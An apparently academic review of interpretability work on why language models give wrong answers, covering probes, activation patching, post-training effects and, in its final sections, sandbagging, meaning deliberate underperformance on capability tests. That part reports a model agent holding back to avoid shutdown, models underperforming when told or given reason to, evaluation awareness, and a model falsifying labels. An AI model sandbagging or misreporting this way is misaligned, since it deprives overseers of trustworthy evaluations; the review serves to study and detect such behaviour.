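Most of this work looked at the last position, where a model may already have combined the choice with the letter. In January 2026, Wong and colleagues also examined earlier positions in two open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They tested the models on a color task and on 2,365 four-option elementary and middle-school science questions from ARC-Easy. In the color task, the prompt says only that "this object" is white, so a model can't rely on knowing an object's usual color.

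Their first probes read the state at the line break after each option and predicted whether that option was correct. They trained the probes on science questions to reduce the risk that a probe would only detect whether an option repeated a word from the question. Accuracy was low in early layers, rose through the middle layers and stayed high through the last layer. Without further training, the same probes ranked the options perfectly in the color task, from layer 12 onward in Llama and layer 20 onward in Qwen.

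After "iron", this signal can only be an assessment of one option, which a choice among four would still have to build on.

Further probes tested for that choice by predicting the winner out of four options from the model's state at the line break after the last option or at one of the tokens in "Answer: (". At the line break, the probes could identify the winner in the middle layers, before the model reached the word "Answer". At the answer tokens, their accuracy stayed low until the late layers and then rose sharply.

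So far, either signal could represent an option's letter rather than its position, because the probes were trained on lists that always ran from A to D, so the third option was always C. Wong and colleagues therefore reassigned the letters at random, left the options in their original order, and applied the probes without retraining them. The metals question might become (C) iron, (A) copper, (D) mercury, (B) tin. Mercury is still third, but its letter is now D.

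| Where the probe reads | Accuracy at naming the winner's place | Accuracy at naming its new letter |
|---|---|---|
| After the last option | High in the middle layers | Collapses in every layer |
| Just before the answer | Collapses | Rises in the late layers, almost to 100% |

The most direct evidence for the two-stage view is that, after the last option, the network contains information about which option wins, independent of its letter. The letter itself becomes readable later, close to where the model prints it.

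The paper describes the probes' target sometimes as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model outputs. These are the same whenever the model is right, so the results describe how models reach correct answers. Because of this ambiguity, they can't show that a model that printed the wrong letter had chosen the right option.

### Position or decision?

The relabeling test kept the options in order, so it cannot show whether the early probe is reading the chosen content ("mercury") or only its place in the list ("third"). A fixed preference for the third option can't explain the result, because the right answer's place varies from question to question and the probe followed it. The signal must therefore depend on what the options contain, even if it encodes only the chosen option's place.

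*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for methods that analyze networks, asks whether models use such a pointer. Its hypothesis is that a model first computes the place of the right answer and then retrieves the symbol at that place. The main method, distributed alignment search, looks for a few directions in the network's states that carry one of these two quantities. It then swaps only that part of a state between two prompts:

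r_patched = r_target + P(r_source − r_target)

Here r_target is the state in the run that the researcher alters, r_source is the state from the other prompt, and P keeps only the part of their difference that lies along the chosen directions. Training adjusts the directions, but not the model, until the swap has the predicted effect.

Suppose the target prompt is the original metals question, with mercury third and labeled C. In the source prompt, mercury is second and the labels are Q, Z, R and X, so the right answer is "Z". The swap should make the model print "B", the second label in the target prompt, if the directions encode the answer's place, and "Z" if they encode its symbol.

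In Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, swapping the place had the predicted effect in 91% to 100% of cases on a small synthetic test, at the best layer for each model. Swapping the symbol worked in 95% to 100%. On ARC-Easy, tested only with Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, swapping the place worked in 84% to 88% of cases and swapping the symbol in 94% to 99%. Some of this success could come from the method more than the model, because training selects directions that make the swap work. But swapping the whole state, which involves no such training, also moved the place correctly in 68% to 99% of cases at the best layer.

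The two-stage view needs a choice that is separate from the letter, and a pointer to a place in the list qualifies. A person can likewise settle on "the third one" before checking which letter it has. But these models have not been shown to hold the chosen content itself, in a form that would stay the same if the options changed places. *MIB* also left out every question that a model answered wrongly, so, like the relabeling test, it provides no direct evidence about errors.

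### Which signals the answer depends on

To test whether the models use these signals, Wong and colleagues also ran patching experiments. In some, they replaced the whole state at the line break after an option. In others, they used the formula above with only the direction their option probe had learned for "this option is right". The corrupted prompt differed from the clean one in either the letters or the texts of two options.

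In the version where the letters change, mercury is C in the clean prompt, but in the corrupted prompt mercury is B and copper is C. The patch can go to the option with the same text, from mercury to mercury, or to the option with the same letter, from mercury to copper. The table gives the faithfulness, which is the share of the lost score for the clean answer, "C", that the patch restored.

| What changed between the prompts | Patch goes to the option with the same | Llama, one direction | Llama, whole state | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, whole state |
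|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Texts | text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Texts | letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The single direction had a strong effect only when the patch matched options by letter. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature is tied to the letter, but the design suggests a simpler explanation. Mercury is the right answer in both prompts, so its score for being right should be about the same in both, and copying that score from mercury in one prompt to mercury in the other changes little. Matching by letter swaps the scores, so copper gets mercury's high score and mercury gets copper's low one. The model then tends to print copper's letter, as expected if it uses these scores to choose. On this reading, the result is good causal evidence that the model assesses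 each option first and that this assessment helps determine the letter.

The whole-state results complicate the second stage of this view. Copying mercury's state from the clean prompt to mercury in the corrupted one restored "C" completely in Llama and by three quarters in Qwen. Since the two prompts differed only in their letters, the copied state must have carried the old letter. The models therefore seem to link each option to its letter while reading the list, and later just retrieve the letter of the option they chose.

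Patching the signal for the overall winner gave a result less favorable to this view. The patch had almost no effect on the answer when applied after the last option, where the winner was already readable, or at the word "Answer". The effect grew at the colon and became very large, exceeding 1, at the opening parenthesis, the last token before the answer.

When two prompts differ only in their letters, the winning option is in the same place in both, so patching a signal for that place should not change the answer. When the option texts swap places, the winner's place changes too. Patching the early signal should then have changed the answer if the model depended on that signal, but it did not. The last position may instead use the state after each option directly, which would make the early summary a by-product. Another copy of the information could also have compensated for the patch.

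The relabeling and patching results thus rule out an account in which the network represents the winner only as a letter. They also make it unlikely that the network's assessments of the options have no effect on its answer. It is still unclear when these assessments turn into a single choice, and this may happen only just before the answer. The model would then still assess the options before selecting a letter, but this is a weaker claim than that it commits to a winner as soon as it has read the list.

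Wong and colleagues also note that they tested two fairly small models with one prompt format, and that models may work differently when a prompt asks for an explanation or for the answer in words. They acknowledge that they did not study known biases, such as a preference for certain positions or for long options. They also caution against comparing the results of the two patching experiments too closely, because one changed a single direction and the other changed several.

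### Reporting a value and reasoning with it

Separate control is also possible outside multiple choice. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (July 2026) gave models an object's color and a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They used distributed alignment search to find one set of directions that controls which color the model reports and another that controls which recipient it names. The table shows how often swapping each set changed each answer.

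| Model | Directions trained to control | Reported color changed | Named recipient changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | the color | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | the recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | the color | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | the recipient | 29% | 100% |

In Qwen, the reported color could change every time while the recipient stayed the same. In Falcon, changing the color also changed the recipient about half the time, so the separation was only partial. A third model, Pythia-2.8b, could not apply the sorting rule, so its test was uninformative. Steele and colleagues used one rule and ran each test with a single random seed. They also report that the two sets of directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon. This adds little, because small sets of random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly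 perpendicular.

The sorting rule is a response mapping much like those in the key-pressing experiments, with a color as the stimulus and a name as the response. If the model chose a color and then applied the rule to it, changing the color should have changed the name, but in Qwen it never did. Perhaps the two answers draw on the same stored fact by different routes, or the color directions affect only the word the model is about to print. In both cases, the value a model reports can differ from the value it reasons with, so asking for the color would not reveal which color the model had used to pick a recipient. The result supports separate control more than a fixed order of choosing and then mapping.

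### Evidence from wrong answers

The best-controlled experiments on multiple choice mostly examine correct answers, but a mapping failure produces a wrong answer. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) studied errors directly in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They found that models often answer incorrectly even when the correct answer can be read from their internal states. These states contained one set of directions for the correct answer and another for the model's prediction. Aligning the two while the model ran reduced the gap between the answers readable from its states and the answers it gave.

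A counting task provides an example without letters. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested models on counting repeated words and traced one failure to a single MLP that responds to the prompt's format and overwrites a correctly encoded count with a fixed wrong one. This is close to a pure output-stage error, although the internal analysis used only one prompt per condition.

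*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) measured how common such errors are in 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words and added 64 random tokens as a distraction. The model then had to give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs were new every time, so a model could not have learned them in training. Fourteen models made enough errors to analyze. When these models gave the wrong word, a linear probe found the right one only about 32% of the time on average, though guessing among the eight words would find it 12.5% of the time. The highest rate was 65%, for OPT-1.3B.

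To check whether the probe was just detecting the most recent word or any word on the list, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and changed only the noun in the question. The probe's answer changed with the noun far more often than it would have if the probe had relied on either shortcut.

They then altered the states of eight models whenever the probe and the output disagreed, pushing them away from the model's output and towards the probe's answer, without using the true answer. Accuracy rose in every model, by 17 percentage points on average. Random pushes of the same size repaired only 2% to 18% of errors. Depending on the model, 64% to 97% of the answers that were already correct stayed correct.

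This shows that some wrong answers occur while the right one is present in a form that can change the output. It does not show whether the model had selected the right answer, because the probe learned from the correct words, not from the model's own choices.

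## The view that the decision itself fails

On this view, a model that prints a wrong answer never chose the right one, even if a probe can read the right answer from it. The model has the information but fails to use it or misuses it when selecting an answer, so a better way of producing letters or words would not help. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe found the correct value in the final layer on 74% of the trials where the model had printed a wrong one, compared with about 2% by guessing. This result could also be taken to mean that the model chose correctly and then failed to express its choice.

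### Readable information is not yet a choice

Researchers train probes, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned and not what the network computes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Then they trained the same kinds of probe on an invented task, for which they had given every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random. A network cannot have computed random labels, so a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing which label goes with which word. The useful quantity is the difference:

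selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the control scores show that the flexible one is much better at memorizing.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present in the model's states. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes can achieve high accuracy on properties that the network does not need for its task. To learn whether a model uses a property, researchers have to interfere with that property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this by removing the property from the states and checking whether the model's predictions changed.

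Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how strongly they affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Most of the features that this probe weighted heavily therefore had little influence on the answer. The prompts told the model to answer incorrectly, so the proportions may differ for ordinary questions. *Linear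 Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3 14B. Probes could often identify a concept's parent category from directions that had only a weak effect on the model's words.

A large gap between probe and answer can therefore fit either view. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models about invented worlds in which, for instance, smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' "Yes" and "No" answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang attribute the gap to the verbal interface, an output-stage explanation. Yet shifting the state along the direction they identified did not reliably change the answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, they also replaced the whole state at the last position with the state from a matched question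 that agrees with common sense, which corrected 57% of the 42 wrong answers they tested. But they made the replacement at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the state has almost been converted into the next word, so its success doesn't show that the model had chosen correctly in the original run.

### Texts ranked backwards

Laubrock studied gaps of this kind in six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Comparing each base model with its post-trained version shows whether this training changes what the model represents or how it uses those representations.

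The models classified German texts by author, answering "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study and never published them, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Laubrock scored each text as the log probability of "KI" minus that of "Mensch", averaged over both orders of the options in the question.

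Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The table shows d′ for the models' own answers to the same plain prompt, before and after post-training.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
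| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average is more reliable than the individual comparisons. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average decrease was similar, at 0.29, but d′ fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

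Many of the d′ values are below zero, which means that human texts tended to score higher for "KI" than AI texts did. A lean towards one answer can't cause this. Suppose an AI text scores −3 and a human text −1, so the model answers "Mensch" to both. A strong lean towards "KI" might add 4 to every score, giving 1 and 3. Both answers change to "KI", but the human text still scores higher, so d′ stays the same.

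A lean toward one answer does explain some apparent cases of hidden knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The conclusion followed in half the cases, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" separated them with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the information the probe found was therefore present in the output logits, but a badly placed threshold kept it from affecting the answer.

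Laubrock also found strong leans toward one answer. In 23 of 36 conditions with the plain prompt, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. A negative d′ in these conditions therefore describes the ranking behind the answers, not a large number of reversed verdicts.

When the models ranked texts backwards, they more likely relied on cues that hold for only some texts than swapped the words "KI" and "Mensch". A swap should reverse the ranking for every kind of text, but the post-trained Gemma 3 12B scored −0.81 on chats and 0.68 on textbook summaries with the same question and answer words. Several post-trained models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although in the chats these were more typical of the students. A probe trained on the newspaper segments made the same kind of error and ranked the chats backwards, with a d′ of about −0.5 in the Gemma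 and Qwen models.

With 16 correctly labeled texts in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 model conditions on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. Part of the problem was evidently that the models associated the wrong properties with AI, rather than that they couldn't tell the texts apart. But the examples did not close the gap between base and post-trained models.

### Negation, where training repaired the answers

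Laubrock repeated the comparison with public data, using 748 pairs of true and false negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," and found that post-training mostly had the opposite effect. The test cannot measure a d′ above 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
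| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The probes were perfectly accurate in every base model, but four of the six models answered poorly until post-training. The two Gemma base models rarely used the words "True" and "False", so OLMo 2 and Apertus provide clearer evidence. Both judged the same kind of statement almost perfectly when it did not contain "not", so again they are unlikely to have swapped the answer words.

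A further probe, trained on the statements without negation, suggests what went wrong. In both base models, it tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. This would happen if the probe detected whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". Laubrock did not test whether the models' answers to individual statements followed this signal.

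Post-training changed little on statements about assorted facts without negation, where the base models' answers were already fairly close to the probes. In OLMo 2, for example, d′ was 1.79 for the answers and 2.15 for the probe. The answers improved only where the models had failed to use information they had.

### Where the change happens

Laubrock tested which layers matter by joining the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another, a method called model stitching. If post-training only changed how a model words its answer, the upper layers should determine the result.

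On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Combining the first eight layers of the base model with the last 24 of the fine-tuned version gave 0.59, and the reverse combination gave −0.50. The early layers had a large effect in both directions, as they did in OLMo 2. For negated statements, the repair depended mainly on layers 9 to 16 of 32 in both models. Stitched models sometimes did better or worse than both models they came from, as in the Apertus example. Stitching therefore shows which weights can carry the difference, but not exactly where the model computes it.

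Laubrock then used activation patching to find where in the prompt the change was, copying states between the base and fine-tuned versions at selected positions. At layer 16, exchanging the states at the words of a textbook summary changed almost nothing, but exchanging those after the summary, at the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference. The Apertus base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42 when given these later states from the fine-tuned version, and the fine-tuned version rose from −0.04 to 0.41 when given the base model's.

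This fits the idea that post-training left the representation of the text alone and changed how later positions used it, though the results from lower layers fit less well. In Apertus, the states at the words of the summary carried part of the difference up to layer 12. For negated statements in OLMo 2, putting only the fine-tuned states at the words of the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statement itself. In Apertus, most of the repair for negated statements appeared at the positions after the statement.

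Laubrock also tested whether training data can set the direction of a judgment. He trained the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations in each condition, plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts with either correct or random labels.

| Labels on the added news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

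Correct labels greatly improved d′ on newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but made the model rank chats backwards. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the scores from a probe of the base model that had learned to recognize AI-written news. The model had learned cues that work for news and applied them to chats, where they indicate the opposite. This doesn't establish why ordinary post-training lowered d′, because the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

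### What to call a misread representation

A mapping failure requires a correct decision, and the authorship results show no sign of one. Classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, and for the chats even a probe on the average of the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached a d′ of 1.48. Information that is readable at that stage is raw evidence, not a decision. The errors came from the decision itself, in which the model weighed this evidence badly.

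Negation is a harder case for this view. To judge "Bokaro is not in China", a model has to combine a fact with a "not", and the probes could read the result at the last position, which is much closer to a finished verdict. If the base models had reached that verdict but output the wrong word, this would be a mapping failure. But when Laubrock shifted the last position's state along the direction that separates true from false statements, the base models' answers moved no more than they did for control directions. After fine-tuning, the same kind of shift moved the answers as expected. The test was not very sensitive in the base models, so it can't rule out a small effect. Still, it is hard to call a verdict the model's decision if it has no detectable influence on the answer.

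Villuri and colleagues distinguish three failures in models whose printed answers carry no information. "Miscalibration" means the output scores rank the cases well but the threshold is in the wrong place. "Misalignment" means a probe can find the answer but the output scores can't separate the cases. "Absence" means neither can. Below-chance ranking fits none of these exactly, because the output scores do carry information, but with the wrong sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a comparable reversal inside networks, where some directions indicate a concept's presence but suppress the concept when researchers strengthen them.

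It seems simpler to count a misread representation as a decision failure than to treat it as a third category between missing knowledge and a mapping failure. A decision can then fail because the model lacks the information, or because it has the information but does not select its answer accordingly. A model that misreads its information needs examples of how to use it rather than more facts.

### When having to answer changes the decision

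Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, had models state their decisions, whereas Laubrock had to infer them from the models' scores. They study assistants that remember a user's preferences and apply them where they don't belong. For example, an assistant that knows someone likes jokes might put one in a letter to the tax office.

They tested Ministral-3-8B, Ministral-3-14B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B on BenchPreS, which has 1,950 preferences, and on two versions of RPEval, which have 803 and 804. RPEval-Ex states the preferences outright, while RPEval-Im leaves the model to infer them from earlier conversations. Of the 3,557 preferences, the model should apply 988 and suppress 2,569.

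The models did well when asked only to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress". Gemma correctly labeled 99% of the BenchPreS preferences that it should suppress. But when asked only to write a response, it used these preferences freely, with a leakage score of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Linear probes could still recover the correct label from the models' states when the prompt asked for a response.

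Jang and colleagues then used a single prompt to ask for the labels followed by the response. They used another model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each preference appeared in the response. Combining the label and response results gives four possible outcomes.

| | Response treats the preference correctly | Response treats it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Label correct** | Correct | Generation error |
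| **Label wrong** | Wrong label, but correct response | Decision error |

Decision errors outnumbered generation errors in eleven of the twelve combinations. When a response misused a preference, the model had usually labeled that preference wrongly and then followed its own label.

The models also labeled preferences less accurately when they had to write a response afterwards. The table gives the share of unwanted preferences that each model correctly labeled "Suppress", first when it only labeled them and then when it also wrote a response.

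| Model | BenchPreS | RPEval-Ex | RPEval-Im |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% → 19% | 81% → 58% | 68% → 50% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% → 66% | 75% → 68% | 66% → 66% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% → 77% | 80% → 73% | 75% → 65% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% → 90% | 74% → 75% | 74% → 63% |

To isolate the cause, Jang and colleagues matched the prompts and computed a score, log P("Apply") − log P("Suppress"), at each label before the model wrote any response. They filled in the earlier labels correctly so that one mistake could not lead to another. Telling the model that a response would follow raised the average score in all twelve combinations, by 0.30 to 5.17. Telling it that it would have to print "Task completed." changed the average by between −1.07 and 0.19. The AUROC stayed within the margin for noise in eleven combinations and fell just outside it in the other. The models could still tell the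 preferences apart about as well as before, but they were more likely to apply them.

This differs from the authorship judgments, where the ranking itself was poor. A shifted threshold should be easy to correct, and subtracting a constant from the scores raised Ministral-3-8B's share of correct "Suppress" labels on BenchPreS from 15% to 71%. The responses also generally leaked less. Reasoning did not remove the problem. In two models that labeled the preferences within their written reasoning, decision errors were the most common kind of error on all three benchmarks.

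### The reply from the two-stage side

Someone who believes that models first choose an answer and then map it to a word can object that a printed "Apply" is already an output. If the evidence ranks the preferences correctly and only the threshold has moved, the fault could arise when the model turns its judgment into a word. The debiasing result doesn't settle this, because correcting the scores of the two words would work whether the fault was in the judgment or in the mapping.

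Printing the labels may also have prevented some generation errors. A model that has just written "Suppress" can read that word while composing its response, which it can't do in ordinary use. Leakage was lower with printed labels than without them in all twelve combinations. In ordinary use, a model might therefore fail to follow a correct decision more often than the error counts suggest. Jang and colleagues show that wrong labels cause many bad responses, but they don't show that decisions are wrong equally often when the model doesn't write them down.

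The tasks are also narrower than the general claim that decisions fail. The model judges authorship, truth or the relevance of a preference by choosing between two words that express the judgment. It never has to compare four options and then find the letter of the best one, so these tasks don't contradict the evidence from multiple-choice questions that information about the winning option appears before its letter. A bad decision also can't explain why early copies of Olmo 7B could name a color from the prompt but not give its letter.

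Villuri and colleagues found limits to their own threshold account that support this reply. The account explained accuracy well across 90 combinations of model and prompt in which the answer words had a natural meaning. When the answers were arbitrary symbols, some results were reversed, and no change of threshold can correct a reversal. Their largest model, Qwen3-8B, also had a plain output problem. When it could answer freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Its accuracy was 84.8% in that condition and 94.3% when it had to choose between the two words.

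The case that the decision itself fails is therefore strongest when a model has to weigh many cues, apply a negation, or judge something while preparing to act on it. It is weakest when the answer is an arbitrary symbol, and it does not apply to agents that write out the right conclusion and then take a different action.

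## The view that the model knows and misreports

An agent that writes out the right conclusion and then acts against it may have something to gain. On the third view of wrong answers, the model withholds the right answer because of the consequences of giving it. Most research on this kind of misreporting studies sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests of ability.

### What "deliberate" means for a model

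Examining what a model's underperformance depends on is more useful than asking the model what it intended, because training has shaped its reply too. The underperformance is deliberate if the model answers worse because of what someone will do with the answers, and would have answered the same questions better without that consequence.

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, give this idea a mathematical form. An imaginary agent goes through T rounds of testing and picks an action in each. More dangerous actions earn higher scores, and the agent wants high scores. But if its total reaches a safety threshold, the evaluators shut it down and it loses everything it has gained. If it stays below the threshold, they release it, and it can do what it likes for another T′ rounds. At any point in the test, the value of the agent's best plan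 is

value = expected reward in the rest of the test + P(passing) · T′ · μ₁

where μ₁ is the average score of the most dangerous action. In one of their examples, μ₁ is 78.4, the test lasts 50 rounds and the agent has 100 free rounds afterwards. Passing is then worth 7,840, so the agent does better to hold back during the test. With a threshold of 1,000, it takes the most dangerous action for roughly the first 5 to 10 rounds and then mixes in weaker ones. With a threshold of 200, it turns sooner to the mildest action, which scores 2.4 on average.

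Dyer and colleagues say the agent sandbags whenever the threshold makes it choose an action with an average score below μ₁. Applying this definition requires only a comparison with the same agent without the threshold, not a theory of what the agent feels or understands. The definition doesn't show whether language models behave like the agent, which exists only in simulations.

Experiments on language models can make the same comparison. *Propensities Please* uses two versions of data-analysis questions. One contains only the task, and the other opens with a note that the model has already answered ten questions correctly and that developers remove the ability to sabotage research from models that get more than ten right. In *Playing dumb*, a forum post, each biosecurity question has a formal version that looks like part of an exam and a casual version that looks like an ordinary user's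 question. This second comparison is harder to interpret because a model might find one wording more difficult for reasons unrelated to how anyone will use the answer.

A model can also score low on a dangerous topic without hiding anything, because developers train models to refuse some requests and a refusal lowers the score. According to a passage quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, OpenAI therefore counts such refusals as successes when it estimates the most a model might be able to do.

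### Underperforming with and without instructions

Models can underperform when told to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol both fell from 84.8% to 68.9% accuracy when instructed to sandbag on 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. On an internal programming test, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse when told to underperform.

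*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, in programming tasks, models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform and then produced correct code. The study suggests that having to write code that runs makes it harder for models to carry out this plan. A stated plan to sandbag is therefore not enough to show that a model has done so.

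In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to detect them. Detection methods that used only accuracy failed. Like the instructed cases, these models show that sandbagging is possible and hard to spot, but not how often a model would do it on its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the same caveat about its findings on Astra, which come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

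Some experiments give the model a reason to fail without telling it to. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that some leading models chose to underperform after reading in their task material that a high score would lead to the removal of the tested ability. This is closer to spontaneous sandbagging, although the experimenters planted the reason.

Evidence from tests without such prompting is thin, and much of it concerns related behavior. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for models that sabotage research without being asked to and detected none. It also found no cases in Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had models label data in a simulated study of AI welfare. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. Falsifying the labels is misreporting but not sandbagging, because the labels did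 not measure the models' ability.

Astra's low rate is only weakly reassuring. At the two highest levels of reasoning effort, Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41.1% and 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehavior are weak evidence of how the model would otherwise behave. A model's awareness of the test matters even more for sandbagging, which is by definition a response to being tested.

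OpenAI also notes that a model's actions alone may not show whether it performed badly on purpose or lacked the ability. Clinicians have the same difficulty with people, and one of their methods for telling the two apart uses only the person's answers.

### The forced-choice test

People sometimes fake memory loss, deafness or an intellectual disability to get compensation or avoid punishment. Clinicians call this malingering. In a forced-choice test, the clinician asks a series of questions with two possible answers each, and the person has to guess when unsure. Someone who knows none of the answers should get about half of them right. A much lower score is evidence that the person recognizes the right answers and avoids them.

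The binomial distribution shows how low a score has to be. If a person guesses on n questions and has a probability q of getting each one right, then

P(k or fewer right) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. With 50 two-option questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average. The probability of getting 17 or fewer right is about 0.016, so a guesser would do this badly in roughly one test out of 60. The probability is 0.032 for 18 or fewer and 0.059 for 19 or fewer. A clinician who accepts a 5% risk of accusing a guesser would therefore draw the line at 18.

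In *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum recommend this calculation for hearing tests with several trials, instead of treating one divided by the number of options as the chance score. With ten options, a guesser gets only 5 of 50 questions right on average, and a score has to be 0 or 1 to fall below chance at the 5% level. Tests with many options therefore need more questions.

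*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Guessing would produce ten wrong answers in a row only about 0.1% of the time, so Tsuji concluded that the man could tell which set was worth more.

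### Few false alarms, many misses

Clinicians judge such a test by its specificity, the share of honest people it clears, and its sensitivity, the share of malingerers it catches. Sensitivity has a different meaning in signal detection theory. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reviews laboratory studies in which the forced-choice test cleared about 95% of honest people but caught only 40% to 60% of those who were faking.

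Many people who fake an impairment escape detection because they mix right and wrong answers, which leaves their scores near chance. In these studies, 45% to 50% report doing this, and another 40% or so report deliberately choosing wrong answers. Even someone who gives the right answer only 40% of the time may go unnoticed, because they will score 18 or lower on a 50-question test only about a third of the time.

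The meaning of a below-chance score also depends on how common faking is. Suppose the test catches half of malingerers and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. If 40% of a group are faking, about 87% of the people it flags are malingerers. If only 10% are faking, the figure falls to 53%. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest people but miss more malingerers. Nobody knows how common faking is among language models.

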